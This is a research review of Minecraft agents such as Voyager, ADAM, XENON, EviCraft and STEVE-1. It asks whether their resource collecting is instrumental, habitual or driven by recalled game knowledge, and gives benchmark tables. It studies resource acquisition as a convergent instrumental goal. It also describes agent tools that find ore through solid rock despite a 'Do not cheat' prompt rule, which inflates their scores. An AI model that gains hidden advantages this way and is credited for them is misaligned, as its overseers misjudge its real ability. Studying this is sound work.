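| Assigned item | Voyager | Voyager without the skill library | AutoGPT with Voyager's skills |
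|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36, in two of three attempts | 39, in one of three |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 | 30, in one of three |
| Bucket of lava | 21 | 27 | Never |
| Compass | 18 | 26 | 30, in two of three |

AutoGPT without those skills, ReAct and Reflexion never obtained any of the four.

This is better evidence of instrumental collecting than free play, because nobody asked for logs or cobblestone. The middle column shows that Voyager without its skill library made a diamond pickaxe in two of three attempts when that was the goal. In free play, it never made a diamond tool in 160 iterations, far more than it needed for those pickaxes. What it collected evidently depended on its goal. The comparison is rough, because there were only three attempts per item and the method of choosing tasks was different. The four goals are also too similar to test for convergence, because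 crafting any of the items from scratch requires a furnace, a stone pickaxe and at least three logs.

In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) changed the goal more radically. They gave the agent screenshots so that it could check its own buildings, and rewrote the curriculum prompt to make the goal building as many diverse things as possible and becoming the best builder in the world. The prompt no longer mentions rare resources or better tools. Over 12 runs of 50 iterations, the agent completed an average of 2.75 different structures, most of them simple. It still gathered resources, but mainly for building.

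This looks like a convergent instrumental goal, since wood was useful to both the explorer and the builder. But the researchers requested some of the gathering here too. They set collecting one log as the first task, set the curriculum to ensure the agent had 16 blocks of dirt before building, and used a pole of wooden planks as the sample task. A cleaner experiment would leave out all three and count the logs and pickaxes under each goal.

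Smyth and Suglia had also changed the language model to GPT-4o. To measure the effect, they ran the original resource-gathering version with GPT-4o and only minimal changes to the prompts. It took 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one, compared with Voyager's original 6 and 11. One of the three runs failed to make an iron pickaxe within 30 iterations. The researchers suspect that the old prompts suited GPT-4 better. If so, how far an agent climbs the tech tree depends partly on how well its prompts fit the model.

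### Working backwards from a target

Voyager's curriculum proposes new tasks based on what the agent already has. Other language-model agents start from a named item and work backwards through the recipe graph until they reach materials they can gather by hand. A controller then carries out the steps, starting with gathering those materials.

The main planners of this kind differ in where they get the steps and what they do when one fails:

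- DEPS, short for "describe, explain, plan and select", has the language model write the plan. After a failure, the model gets a description of what happened, explains what went wrong and revises the plan, and a selector chooses among the available subgoals.
- Ghost in the Minecraft splits the target into a tree of subgoals. Each one specifies the materials and tools it needs, and these become subgoals in turn.
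- JARVIS-1 remembers plans that succeeded and retrieves those from similar situations.
- Optimus-1 stores its knowledge of the game as a graph, so it can look up what an item depends on, and it also retrieves summaries of past successes and failures.

A backward planner should include logs in its plan only when the target requires them. This makes its planning goal-directed in a way that Voyager's first task isn't, although a planner with the wrong recipe will collect the wrong things. The designers still have to supply the target. Without one, the planner has no basis for collecting anything, whereas Voyager's first task would still be to collect a log.

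How much the planning contributes is clearest when the controller stays the same. *MineEvolve* compared several systems with STEVE-1 as their shared controller and GPT-5.5, a much newer model than GPT-4, as the planner. It also tested STEVE-1 alone. The figures are the percentage of attempts that succeeded, starting from an empty inventory:

| System | Wooden tasks | Iron tasks | Diamond tasks | All 70 tasks |
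|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 alone | 25.6 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| DEPS | 86.4 | 20.3 | 3.7 | 31.7 |
| JARVIS-1 | 94.2 | 38.4 | 10.3 | 44.0 |
| Optimus-1 | 98.6 | 49.3 | 15.3 | 48.9 |
| MineEvolve | 99.2 | 60.1 | 18.9 | 54.9 |

STEVE-1 learned from human play, so it can chop trees and dig. Without instructions from the planner on what to collect next, it almost never got as far as iron on these tasks.

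### Repairing a plan that fails

Knowing the recipes is no longer the main difficulty for these planners. MineEvolve's overall success rate ranged only from 48.4% to 54.9% across five different language models used as the planner, and it beat DEPS by over 20 percentage points with each one. The agents' remaining failures often come from small problems such as a blocked path, a missing tool or a crafting menu in the wrong state.

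*MineEvolve* turns experience into two kinds of written advice. A "skill" is a sequence of steps that worked, with the conditions for using it. A "remedy" describes a failure and how to fix it. If the agent tries to make a tool without a crafting table, for example, the system writes a remedy that says to get a table, place it and try the recipe again. It then inserts the missing step into the unfinished part of the plan and leaves the completed part alone. The agent may therefore add wood to its plan because it has just found that it can't continue without it.

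The planner's instructions also discourage stockpiling with the line "Keep only necessary prerequisites for the target task", which is nearly the opposite of Voyager's request for diversity and upgrades. In one sample prompt, the target is an iron pickaxe and the agent already has three iron ingots and two sticks. Only the crafting table is missing, so the shortest plan needs at most one log and no other pickaxe. An agent that followed this instruction well would collect little, but here too the behavior would come partly from what people asked for.

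Practice on easier tasks helped the system obtain diamonds. When it started with no stored advice and saved none, it succeeded in 2.9% of attempts at the diamond tasks. Learning only from diamond tasks raised this to 13.9%. Learning only from the lower levels, from wood to redstone, raised it to 16.4%, and a mixture of the two did best, at 17.6%. Advice about crafting tables, smelting and getting past obstacles is useful for many targets, at least within one tech tree, so it is more plausibly convergent than any particular stack of logs.

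## Testing whether knowledge of the game drives the collecting

When someone asks a language-model agent for a pickaxe, the agent may gather wood because the model learned from guides and wikis that pickaxes require planks, or because it worked this out from what happened in the game. We can't tell which from the agent's success, because it would walk to a tree either way. Comparing models doesn't help much either. Voyager found more items when GPT-4 wrote its programs than when GPT-3.5 did, but GPT-4 probably knows more about Minecraft, and it also writes better code.

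Researchers have therefore changed the rules, withheld knowledge that agents usually have, or supplied knowledge that they lack.

### A pickaxe made of sand

Suppose the first pickaxe takes two sticks and three sand, instead of the usual two sticks and three planks. The agent starts on a beach with trees nearby. An agent that recalls the usual recipe will keep trying to use planks, while one that infers the recipe will switch to sand once it finds evidence in the game that the recipe is different.

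Both agents must still chop trees, because the sticks and the crafting table are made of wood. An agent needs three logs (nine planks) in total for the old recipe and two logs (six planks) for the new one. Counting logs would barely distinguish the agents, so the researchers should check the game's record to see whether each agent collected sand and what it put in the crafting grid.

| Situation | Recalling agent | Inferring agent |
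|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives the new recipe | Gathers three logs and no sand | Gathers two logs and three sand |
| Nobody mentions the change | Tries planks and fails | Also tries planks and fails |
| After the failure | Tries planks again or fetches more wood | Tries other materials, eventually sand |
| It needs a second pickaxe | Starts with planks again | Goes straight to the sand |

An agent's first attempt is uninformative if it hasn't been told about the change. The feedback also has to be accurate, because a sensible agent will fetch more planks if an error message wrongly indicates that they are needed. Even someone who had never played Minecraft would guess that a "wooden pickaxe" takes wood, so a careful experimenter would give the item a meaningless name.

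### ADAM and the end of Voyager's head start

Yu and Lu (2024) ran a similar experiment in *ADAM*. They removed some of the requirements for getting a diamond and added others, then compared their own agent, ADAM, with Voyager and three simpler agents. All five used GPT-4 Turbo. Each agent had three attempts of up to 200 steps, and the table gives the average number of steps in successful attempts.

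| Agent | Wooden tool, ordinary rules | Wooden tool, changed rules | Diamond, ordinary rules | Diamond, changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 8 | 95, in two of three | 113, in two of three | Never |
| ADAM | 23 | 28 | 68 | 109, in two of three |
| AutoGPT | 49, in two of three | 82, in two of three | Never | Never |
| Reflexion | 60 | 76, in two of three | Never | Never |
| ReAct | 51, in two of three | 91, in two of three | Never | Never |

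Voyager made a wooden tool at least six times as fast as the three simpler agents under the ordinary rules, but was slower than all of them under the changed rules. This suggests that its early speed came mostly from knowing the game.

But the experiment wasn't entirely fair to Voyager, because Yu and Lu kept its error messages about missing ingredients even where these might no longer match the recipes. Some of Voyager's difficulty may therefore have come from incorrect messages rather than from the model relying on its prior knowledge of the game.

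ADAM learns what each action requires by experiment:

1. It takes the action several times while carrying every item it has found so far, and records what disappears and what appears.
2. GPT-4 Turbo guesses from these records which items the action requires.
3. ADAM repeats the action without each of those items in turn. If it still gets the product, it crosses the missing item off the list.

In one example, the model guessed that making planks takes logs and a crafting table. ADAM tried again without the table, got planks, and removed the table from its list of requirements. It uses such lists to plan when it has a target.

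ADAM's experiments rely on unusual help, because it can start a trial already holding any item it has found before. We also cannot tell from its first log whether it sees a use for wood, because gathering a log is the only action available to it at the start apart from walking and turning.

Yu and Lu also tested knowledge and inference separately by swapping the language model inside ADAM. They trained some models further on Minecraft recipes, which improved the models' knowledge of the ordinary game. The table shows how many of 35 sets of requirements each version got right after ADAM had tested the guesses.

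| Model | Ordinary rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 32 |
| Llama 2 70B | 23 | 16 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained on recipes | 27 | 15 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on recipes | 5 | 0 |

Studying the recipes helped Llama 2 70B under the ordinary rules but didn't help at all once the rules changed. GPT-4 Turbo got everything right in both games, though it struggled inside Voyager. Evidently it could infer new requirements when the software gave it clean records and a way to check its guesses, so how much an agent relies on recall depends partly on the software around the model.

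### XENON: learning from failed recipes

Smaller models may not have much knowledge of the game to recall. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, what each of 75 items requires. It named the right ingredients for 23% of the items, and the right ingredients and quantities for only 8%. It also named some items that don't exist.

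Their agent, XENON, starts from these guesses and three plans written by people. It plans backwards from a target item and learns only whether each step succeeded. If every way of getting an item keeps failing, XENON discards its list of ingredients for that item and borrows from the recipes of similarly named items it has already obtained. When it gets an item, it records what the game used up. The language model helps choose actions but doesn't correct the recipes.

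Lee and colleagues tested this in a text version of Minecraft, where walking and aiming can't go wrong. They replaced one ingredient in some of the recipes with another chosen at random. These are the percentages of 67 items whose requirements the agent had right after 3,000 steps:

| Who corrects the recipes | Ordinary recipes | Changed recipes |
|---|---|---|
| XENON's procedure | 97 | 97 |
| The language model, shown its failures | 57 | 30 |
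| Nobody | 53 | 13 |

The paper calls the model's self-correction ineffective, and it was much worse than XENON's procedure. But self-correction more than doubled the score under the changed recipes, so even this small model was doing more than repeating what it remembered.

The model corrected itself better when the agent knew which recipes had changed. In another test, the recipes for seven items changed halfway through, and the agent learned which items were affected but not how. With the model correcting itself, the agent relearned 80% of the changed recipes, compared with 49% for a similar agent without correction and all seven for XENON.

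After more than three unsuccessful revisions, XENON collects eight of every material it has seen used in a recipe, then tries again. An agent that doesn't know what a goal requires has a reason to collect some of everything, so collecting could increase when an agent knows less about the game. However, Lee and colleagues wrote XENON's rule themselves, so it isn't evidence that an agent would arrive at this strategy unaided.

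The strategy can also backfire. The team adapted ADAM so that it gathered eight of every known material before attempting any new item. With STEVE-1 moving the player, ADAM never got more than seven gold in a game, so it never tried to make anything new.

### Mars: how much is the rules and how much is the world?

A changed game may be harder regardless of what the agent knows. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to check this. Mars is a version of Crafter, the two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, with strange rules. In one of its worlds, mining stone yields diamonds, and making a table takes two diamonds. The researchers tested several agents built on GPT-4 and trained DreamerV3 from scratch in each world for a million steps. DreamerV3 starts with no knowledge of either game, so its scores roughly indicate how hard each world is. The scores are mostly points for achievements.

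| World | ReAct | Skill library | Skill library plus rule-finding | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Changed terrain | 7.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Changed requirements | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Changed requirements and survival rules | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| All three changed | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

In the world with changed requirements and survival rules, DreamerV3 lost about a sixth of its ordinary score while ReAct lost four-fifths. The world was therefore not much harder for an agent that learned it from scratch. It was much harder for one that arrived with expectations and had little time to revise them. (Each kind of change was tested in only one world, so the exact figures could easily have come out differently.)

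The skill library, a simplified version of Voyager's, did worst when only the requirements changed. It stores plans that worked but no record of those that failed, and it commits to several steps at a time. ReAct decides one step at a time, and Tang and colleagues think this helped it adapt. The rule-finding version pauses after each subgoal to write down what the rules might be. This helped, but after five games it had found only about 28% of the true rules, and it had the most trouble finding rules about what things require.

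Telling ReAct the rules raised its score from 1.5 to 4.9 in the world with changed requirements and survival rules, and from 7.7 to 7.9 in ordinary Crafter. Ignorance of the rules thus explains only about half of the gap between the two worlds. ReAct also had trouble acting on rules it had been given.

In the world where only the requirements changed, the agent with the skill library could mine diamonds by hand, and it collected them more often than in ordinary Crafter. But it placed a table less often, even though a table required only two diamonds. Collecting a diamond earns a point by itself, so the agent had a reason to pick one up even if it saw no further use for it.

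Mars doesn't include anything like the sand pickaxe. Tang and colleagues didn't change the materials for tools because the tools' names reveal them. Most of the models in these experiments are also a year or more out of date, and current ones may abandon a wrong recipe much sooner.

### Planners with every belief written down

It is hard to tell what an agent that uses a language model knew beforehand. Researchers avoided this problem in Polycraft, a modified version of Minecraft, by using planners that start with a written list of rules. The usual goal is to make a pogo stick. *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)* (2023) describes an agent that chops trees, makes planks, sticks and a tree tap, uses the tap to get rubber from a tree, and combines the materials. *NovelCraft* (2022) puts the whole plan at about 60 actions.

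In *RAPid-Learn*, Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022) changed the rules of a simple grid version of this task. In one variant, the agent can no longer break trees without an axe. In another, rubber comes only from a new kind of tree, and the agent has to place the tap in front of it. The original plan fails at the changed step every time because the planner's rules don't cover the change.

RAPid-Learn then uses reinforcement learning only for the failed step. The agent experiments, favoring actions and objects that weren't in its rules, and earns a reward when it reaches a situation from which the old plan can continue. It saves what it learned and goes back to making the pogo stick. It needed less practice than agents that adapted by reinforcement learning alone. The source of each belief is clear in this case, because the programmers supplied the original rules and the agent discovered the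 exception.

### Withholding the facts and handing them back

In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) removed an existing Minecraft agent's memory of successful plans, which they call "knowledge contamination". They also replaced its language model with Qwen-plus and its controller with one that sees only the screen. The modified agent succeeded at every easy task but only 10% of the hard ones, such as making a stone pickaxe. It sometimes tried to mine stone with its bare hands.

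Three things changed at once, so the low score doesn't measure the value of the memory alone. The same agent's recovery is better evidence. Its success on hard tasks rose by nearly 70 percentage points when it could ask a person for help after repeated failures. But not all of this help supplied missing recipes. The agent also got stuck looking for trees in a desert, where it needed advice to search elsewhere.

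Other systems give the agent facts about the game from the start. In *VistaWise*, Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that language models can get Minecraft's requirements wrong, so they built a graph of the requirements from online text. Their agent looks up the part of the graph that connects the player to the current target, and it obtained a diamond in 33% of attempts. *BiPACE* (2026) uses TextCraft, a text game based on Minecraft's crafting, with a prompt that lists the recipes and forbids the model to invent others. An agent can succeed there without remembering any recipe, so the task mainly tests whether it can use the listed recipes to reach a goal.

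### What a newcomer could work out

To filter tasks for MineExplorer, Ju and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether someone who had never played Minecraft could complete each one with common sense. Chopping trees, smelting iron and building a house passed, but crafting a piston, brewing a potion and building a Nether portal didn't, because they require knowledge specific to the game.

Which tasks count as common sense is debatable. "Mine diamond ore" counts because people mine ore in the real world. But a newcomer couldn't know that mining it with a stone pickaxe destroys the ore and yields nothing. The filter identifies tasks whose general idea is familiar, but some of them still depend on an arbitrary fact about tools.

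The models have almost certainly read about Minecraft, so they could succeed on these tasks either by using that knowledge or by working out what to do. Failures are more informative, because the game's odd recipes can't explain a failure on a task that a newcomer could have worked out. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 33% of chains with two tasks, 21% of those with three and 12% of those with four. People who reviewed its unfinished steps found that getting lost was the most common cause and attributed only about 10% to pursuing the wrong goal, so it probably saw what was needed in most cases.

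### Where a belief comes from and how an agent uses it

Even if a model learned about planks only from a wiki, its collecting can still be instrumental. A cook who learned from a book that bread takes flour buys flour to bake bread but not to make an omelette. Goel and colleagues' planner is an even clearer case. People typed in all its initial information about trees, yet it chops them only because its plan for a pogo stick requires wood.

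This reply seems right, but it applies only to some of what a model might recall. Guides to Minecraft contain both facts and routines. A fact such as "a pickaxe takes planks" gives an agent a reason to find wood only if it wants a pickaxe, but an agent can follow a routine such as "start by collecting wood" whatever it wants. An agent following the routine would be collecting out of habit, even if it had learned the habit from text and never seen anyone play.

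Changing the recipes doesn't show whether an agent is using its beliefs to reach a goal or following a routine, because it will gather the wrong things if either the beliefs or the routine are outdated. To tell the difference, researchers would have to keep the recipes the same and change the goal. They can therefore learn a lot from Voyager's collapse under the changed rules about where its beliefs came from, but little about whether it was using them to reach a goal.

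The source of an agent's beliefs affects how far the results generalize. An agent that relies on recall recognizes that a resource is useful only if someone has already written about it, and people have written a great deal about wood in Minecraft. In an unfamiliar world, the same agent could walk past the most useful material, or carry two diamonds and never use them to make a table.

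## How the agents' tools make collecting easier

An agent can know that diamonds lie deep underground but not where the nearest one is. People usually have to dig for a long time to find one, but many language-model agents skip this search because the software that connects the model to the game does it for them.

### Inside a call to mineBlock

Voyager's programs collect most blocks by calling a function named mineBlock with a type of block and a quantity. Wang and colleagues wrote the function by hand, and it has two steps:

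1. It calls findBlocks, a Mineflayer function that goes through the blocks around the player and returns the positions of those with the right name. The search covers everything within 32 blocks, a sphere of about 137,000 positions.
2. It passes the results to an add-on called *mineflayer-collectblock*, which plans a route to each block, goes there, breaks the block with a suitable tool and picks up what drops.

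Neither step checks whether the player could see the block. Mineflayer's documentation lists a separate function for that, canSeeBlock, but mineBlock doesn't use it.

Minecraft's server divides the world into chunks, which are columns 16 blocks wide and 16 long that run from the bottom of the world to the top. It sends each player's computer the full contents of the chunks nearby. The ordinary game draws only the surfaces in view, but Mineflayer keeps all the data, so findBlocks can locate a diamond inside solid rock as easily as a tree in a field.

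Players generally call it cheating when someone uses a modified version of the game to see through rock, and some servers take measures against it. *Configuring Anti-Xray*, by stonar96, describes a mode of a popular server program that sends players fake stone in place of ores. A Mineflayer agent on a server using this mode would receive the fake stone too.

Voyager's prompt tells GPT-4 to always search within 32 blocks and adds "Do not cheat." This rule limits only how far the agent can search, so the agent can still find ore through rock within that distance.

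The agent therefore gets credit in its score for searching that the tool does. Wang and colleagues explained that they didn't compare Voyager directly with agents that play from the screen because Mineflayer handles much of the seeing and moving that those agents have to learn.

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, say one limit of their result is that Mineflayer gave their agents information about blocks behind solid rock and planned their routes. Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MineNPC-Task*, argue that access to hidden information makes agents look more competent than they are. Their benchmark forbids teleporting and limits searches to loaded chunks, a limit they call "a practical proxy for line of sight". It is a poor proxy underground, because the ore beneath a player's feet is always in a loaded chunk.

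### Two versions of what the agent can know

How much this matters was hard to tell until researchers could change what the tools read and keep everything else the same. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCraft*, built a version of Minecraft that does this. Their agents play under one of two conditions:

- With **perceived information**, the agent and its tools can use only what the agent has seen or touched. The software traces lines from the player's eyes in every direction, up to 64 blocks, and records the first solid surface that each line hits. It drops a record after 20 seconds if the agent hasn't seen the block again.
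- With **standard access**, the agent and its tools can use every block and creature in the chunks around the player, as Mineflayer's tools do. This reaches at least 64 blocks sideways and the full height of the world.

The team checked the difference with scripted scenes. In one, they sealed a diamond ore behind a wall and called the collecting tool. With standard access, the tool mined the ore. With perceived information, it found nothing to mine until the player had walked round and seen the ore.

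Yi and colleagues then ran six language models in the same agent software, with the same prompts and tools. Each model played two tasks in ten worlds, five times per world under each condition. In the first task, Survival, the agent has an hour of game time to get as far as it can toward activating an End portal, the gateway to the dragon. The task has 22 milestones, from a log (10 points) through a diamond (150) to the active portal (300), and the score is the value of the furthest one reached. In the second task, Discovery, the agent has two hours to obtain as many different types of item as possible.

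| Model | Survival score, perceived information | Survival score, standard access | Item types, perceived information | Item types, standard access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154 | 198 | 137 | 172 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 140 | 177 | 119 | 133 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 138 | 178 | 94 | 114 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136 | 169 | 69 | 83 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122 | 158 | 54 | 75 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46 | 56 | 19 | 19 |

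The three mid-sized "Flash" models obtained a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs with perceived information and in 76% to 94% with standard access. Kimi, the strongest model, obtained one in 72% of runs with perceived information, so access to hidden blocks raised the success rate more than using a better model did. The weakest model gained little from standard access, probably because it seldom got far enough to need anything buried.

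The agent software came with written advice on how deep each ore lies and how to dig for diamonds, and the agents followed it, so a lack of game knowledge doesn't explain the gap. With perceived information, between 82% and 92% of the Flash models' runs got as far as an iron pickaxe, since iron is common and often visible in caves, but most of those runs then failed to find a diamond. Doubling DeepSeek's time to two hours raised its diamond rate from 32% to 46%, still far below the 90% it reached in one hour with standard access.

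### Where the advantage comes from

Yi and colleagues also cut the Survival task into 11 stages and gave DeepSeek the items it needed to start each one. Five stages involved no search for anything hidden, such as collecting logs or making a stone pickaxe. DeepSeek completed these in 148 of 150 attempts with perceived information and 149 of 150 with standard access. In the five stages where it had to locate something hidden, such as iron, diamonds or a fortress, it succeeded 41 times out of 150 with perceived information and 125 times with standard access. (The remaining stage was a fight that it usually lost either way.)

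The diamond stage shows how much harder collecting is when the agent has to search. With standard access, DeepSeek made a diamond pickaxe in all 30 attempts and typically travelled 66 blocks. With perceived information, it succeeded in 11 attempts and typically travelled 163 blocks. Thirty human volunteers with the same tools and perceived information succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts, so the stage was possible without seeing through rock, but the model wasn't very good at searching.

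The two conditions differ in more than line of sight, because standard access also has a different range and doesn't forget a block after 20 seconds. To separate these factors, the team changed one thing at a time and measured how much of the gap in Survival scores each change closed:

$$R = \frac{Y_{\text{changed}} - Y_{\text{perceived}}}{Y_{\text{standard}} - Y_{\text{perceived}}}$$

Here Y is the average score under each condition. R is 0 if the change has no effect and 1 if it has the same effect as standard access.

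| What the agent and its tools can use | DeepSeek: share of gap closed | DeepSeek: runs with a diamond | GLM: share of gap closed | GLM: runs with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived information | 0% | 32% | 0% | 32% |
| The same, without the line-of-sight test | 93% | 86% | 96% | 76% |
| Perceived information for the model, standard access for its tools | 70% | 80% | 98% | 88% |
| Standard access | 100% | 90% | 100% | 76% |

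Removing only the line-of-sight test closed nearly the whole gap. Range mattered much less. When the team limited standard access to 32 blocks, the distance in Voyager's prompt meant to prevent cheating, DeepSeek kept 98% of its advantage.

The third row of the table matters most for interpreting other agents. In that condition, the model reads descriptions only of things it has perceived, and its queries about the world return only information about those things. But the tools it calls can search everything nearby. This was enough to recover most of the advantage. The estimates are rough (95% intervals of 48% to 92% for DeepSeek and 81% to 121% for GLM), but both are well above zero.

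A good part of what makes collecting easier is a tool that digs a tunnel until it comes across the kind of block the agent requested. In 737 of DeepSeek's 851 calls, the tool returned a target's location before breaking any blocks.

Yi and colleagues read the published code of ADAM and MineLand and found that both restrict what the model is shown, but their tools still choose targets from the part of the world the game has loaded. JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1 avoid this problem because their controllers search using the picture on the screen. Their planners may look worse than Voyager's partly for that reason.

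*EviCraft* doesn't test Voyager itself, which can't run in the new software without changes. It probably also understates how much standard access helps compared with playing from a screen. Even with perceived information, its agents see in all directions and in the dark, and never mistake one block for another. When the team narrowed DeepSeek's view to roughly what a screen shows, its diamond rate fell from 32% to 10%.

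### What agents collect when searching is easy

In the Discovery task, agents could gather whatever they liked, and standard access changed what they ended up with. The table gives the change in the number of item types for the five models that collected more than a handful of each kind:

| Where the items come from | Examples | Change with standard access |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted from surface materials | Slabs, stairs, dyes made from flowers | −5% to +20% |
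| Blocks on the surface | Logs | +7% to +15% |
| Creatures or loot | Saddles, ink sacs | +52% to +69% |
| Buried resources and other dimensions | Iron tools, glowstone dust | +27% to +93% |

Access to hidden information helps agents most in collecting things buried in rock or that move out of sight. It helps little with wood, because trees stand in the open. It therefore can't explain why agents start by chopping trees, although it may explain much of what they gather later.

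The tools also make chopping trees easier. *EviCraft* doesn't measure this effect because its agents had the same tools under both conditions. A Voyager program can collect a log with one line of code, while VPT had to control every movement. DreamerV3 played an easier version of the game but still had to find and chop the tree itself. The full effect of an agent's interface on collecting is probably larger than the gap between the two conditions in *EviCraft*.

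### Why item counts are a poor measure of motive

Each model in *EviCraft* had the same instructions under both conditions, so a difference in what it collected isn't evidence that it was trying to do something different. Kimi found 35 more types of item with standard access because they were easier to find.

Faster search can also change what an agent should collect. Suppose an agent wants to build a stone house, and an iron pickaxe would save it two minutes of mining. If a tool can lead it straight to iron and the whole detour takes one minute, it should make the pickaxe. If it has to search caves for ten minutes, it should use the stone pickaxe it already has. Its final goal is the same house in both cases. Bostrom's condition about effort applies here, since a tool that makes iron easy to find can make it worth collecting for many goals.

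Standard access doesn't raise every count, either. In the Discovery task, DeepSeek dug blindly about 140 times per run with perceived information and only 20 times with standard access. Someone who counted digging would think DeepSeek was much keener on mining with perceived information, while someone who counted iron tools would think the opposite. DeepSeek also made fewer kinds of stone and wood products with standard access, perhaps because it spent more time fetching things from underground.

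Because Voyager and VPT have different tools, comparing Voyager's 63 types of item with what VPT gathered in an hour doesn't show that language models have a stronger drive to acquire resources. Comparisons between agents with the same tools, such as Voyager and AutoGPT, are safer, but their results still depend on both motive and skill. To learn about motive, researchers would have to keep the model and its tools the same and change the goal.

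*EviCraft* does the reverse, and both of its goals involve collecting. The Survival instructions name iron ingots as a key milestone, and the Discovery instructions tell the agent to "obtain as many different item types as you can". Everything the agents picked up was either requested or a step toward something requested. The same software could test whether easy access draws an agent away from its goal. It would be doing so if an agent asked only to reach the sea stopped to mine diamonds when a tool could find them, but not when it had to search for them itself.

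## What agents collect when the goal needs no items

An agent told to walk to the sea hasn't been asked for any items, and logs won't get it there sooner. An experimenter can test whether the agent collects out of habit by starting it with the same tools at the same spot in the same world, changing only the instruction, and counting the logs it gathers. If it gathers as many on the way to the sea as it does with no instruction, it is collecting out of habit. If it gathers none, its collecting depends on the goal, either because wood doesn't help with that goal or because nobody asked for any.

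The count can mislead in several ways:

- Some instructions take the agent past more trees than others. An agent that wanders through a forest has many chances to chop, while one that swims out to sea has none.
- Wood may turn out to be useful. In a long game, even an agent that only has to explore benefits from a sword and a shelter. A new world starts in the morning, so a game of a few minutes largely avoids this problem.
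- The agent may not understand the instruction. If the word "explore" has no effect on it, it will do whatever it does by default, and its logs are no evidence about how it treats exploring.
- The agent may pick up some items by accident, such as dirt when it aims at grass and hits the ground.

A good test therefore includes a check that the instruction changed something it should have changed, such as how far the agent travelled.

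### VPT with captions as instructions

The original VPT takes no instructions, but Baker and colleagues also trained a version that does. People often talk while they play, and about 17,000 hours of the videos came with captions. The team cut these videos into 30-second pieces, converted each piece's captions into 4,096 numbers that represent their meaning, and gave the model these numbers along with the picture. The model could then learn that players who talk about chopping wood tend to chop wood.

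The team ran 1,000 five-minute games for each of seven instructions. They recorded how far the agent got from its starting point and how many wheat seeds, oak logs and blocks of dirt it collected.

| Instruction | What stood out |
|---|---|
| "I'm going to explore" | It travelled much farther |
| "I'm going to find water" | It travelled much farther and collected fewer oak logs |
| "I'm going to collect seeds" | It collected the most seeds, with some extra travel and a little extra dirt |
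| "I'm going to chop wood" | It collected the most oak logs, with a little extra dirt |
| "I'm going to collect dirt" | It collected a lot of dirt |
| "I'm going to dig as far as possible" | It collected a lot of dirt |
| "I'm going to make a house" | It took no clear extra steps towards a house |

The agent traveled more when given the "explore" and "water" instructions, which indicates that it understood them. Neither instruction required items, and the agent collected fewer oak logs with either one than when it was told to chop wood. The instruction therefore affected how much wood it collected, so habit alone can't explain its collecting.

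But the agent still seems to have gathered wood when told to "explore". It collected notably few logs only under the "water" instruction, and Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because no trees grow in water. An agent that habitually chopped every tree it passed would produce the same result.

Two features of the experiment also make it harder to interpret. None of the seven instructions was blank, so there is no default amount of wood to compare with. And the team counted only oak, the most common wood, so an agent that went from an oak forest into a spruce forest while exploring could keep chopping without adding to the count.

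The unrequested wood may also come from using captions as instructions. A player who says "I'm going to explore" may well chop a few trees on the way, so the model could have learned that exploring includes chopping trees.

In another experiment, the team opened the crafting window, gave the agent materials and told it what to make. The instruction had no significant effect on what it made. When told to make a wooden pickaxe while it had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one. Baker and colleagues attribute this to what human players usually craft next with those materials, though a preference for better tools could also explain it. Giving the agent materials for a useful item that people rarely make would be a fairer test of the two explanations.

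### STEVE-1 and unrelated instructions

STEVE-1 follows instructions much better. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) built it by further training a version of VPT on about a month of play, using moments up to ten seconds ahead as goals. MineCLIP, the model that matches video clips with sentences, turned each goal into numbers. A second, smaller model translates written instructions into the same form.

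Lifshitz and colleagues compared STEVE-1 with an unprompted version of VPT and with the captioned version, using the instruction that fits each measure. The last column below is the first set of figures divided by the second.

| Measure | STEVE-1 compared with unprompted VPT | STEVE-1 compared with captioned VPT | Captioned VPT compared with unprompted VPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 75 times as much | 3.3 times | About 23 times |
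| Seeds | 22 times | 8.1 times | About 2.7 times |
| Distance | 4.3 times | 2.2 times | About 2 times |
| Wood | 4.9 times | 4.4 times | About 1.1 times |

Asking captioned VPT for dirt greatly increased how much it collected, but asking for wood hardly did. It collected only about a tenth more wood than the unprompted agent, even though its games lasted five minutes instead of two and a half. The unprompted agent was a version trained on the opening minutes of new games, when people gather a lot of wood, so it was especially prone to chopping trees. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that such a model chops wood almost by default and doesn't do the same with dirt.

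The more important result for a no-items test is that STEVE-1 collected less of an item than unprompted VPT did when given an unrelated instruction, such as breaking a flower. Lifshitz and colleagues ran each of their instructions in the same ten worlds. If STEVE-1 gathered items out of habit, regardless of its goal, it would have collected as much as VPT.

For dirt, the paper gives exact averages:

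| Instruction | Dirt collected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
| A longer prompt with five phrases about dirt and digging | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

The agent picked up two or three blocks of dirt while collecting seeds, although neither of the first two instructions needs dirt. This probably happened because seeds come from grass, which grows on dirt, so few people would call it acquiring resources.

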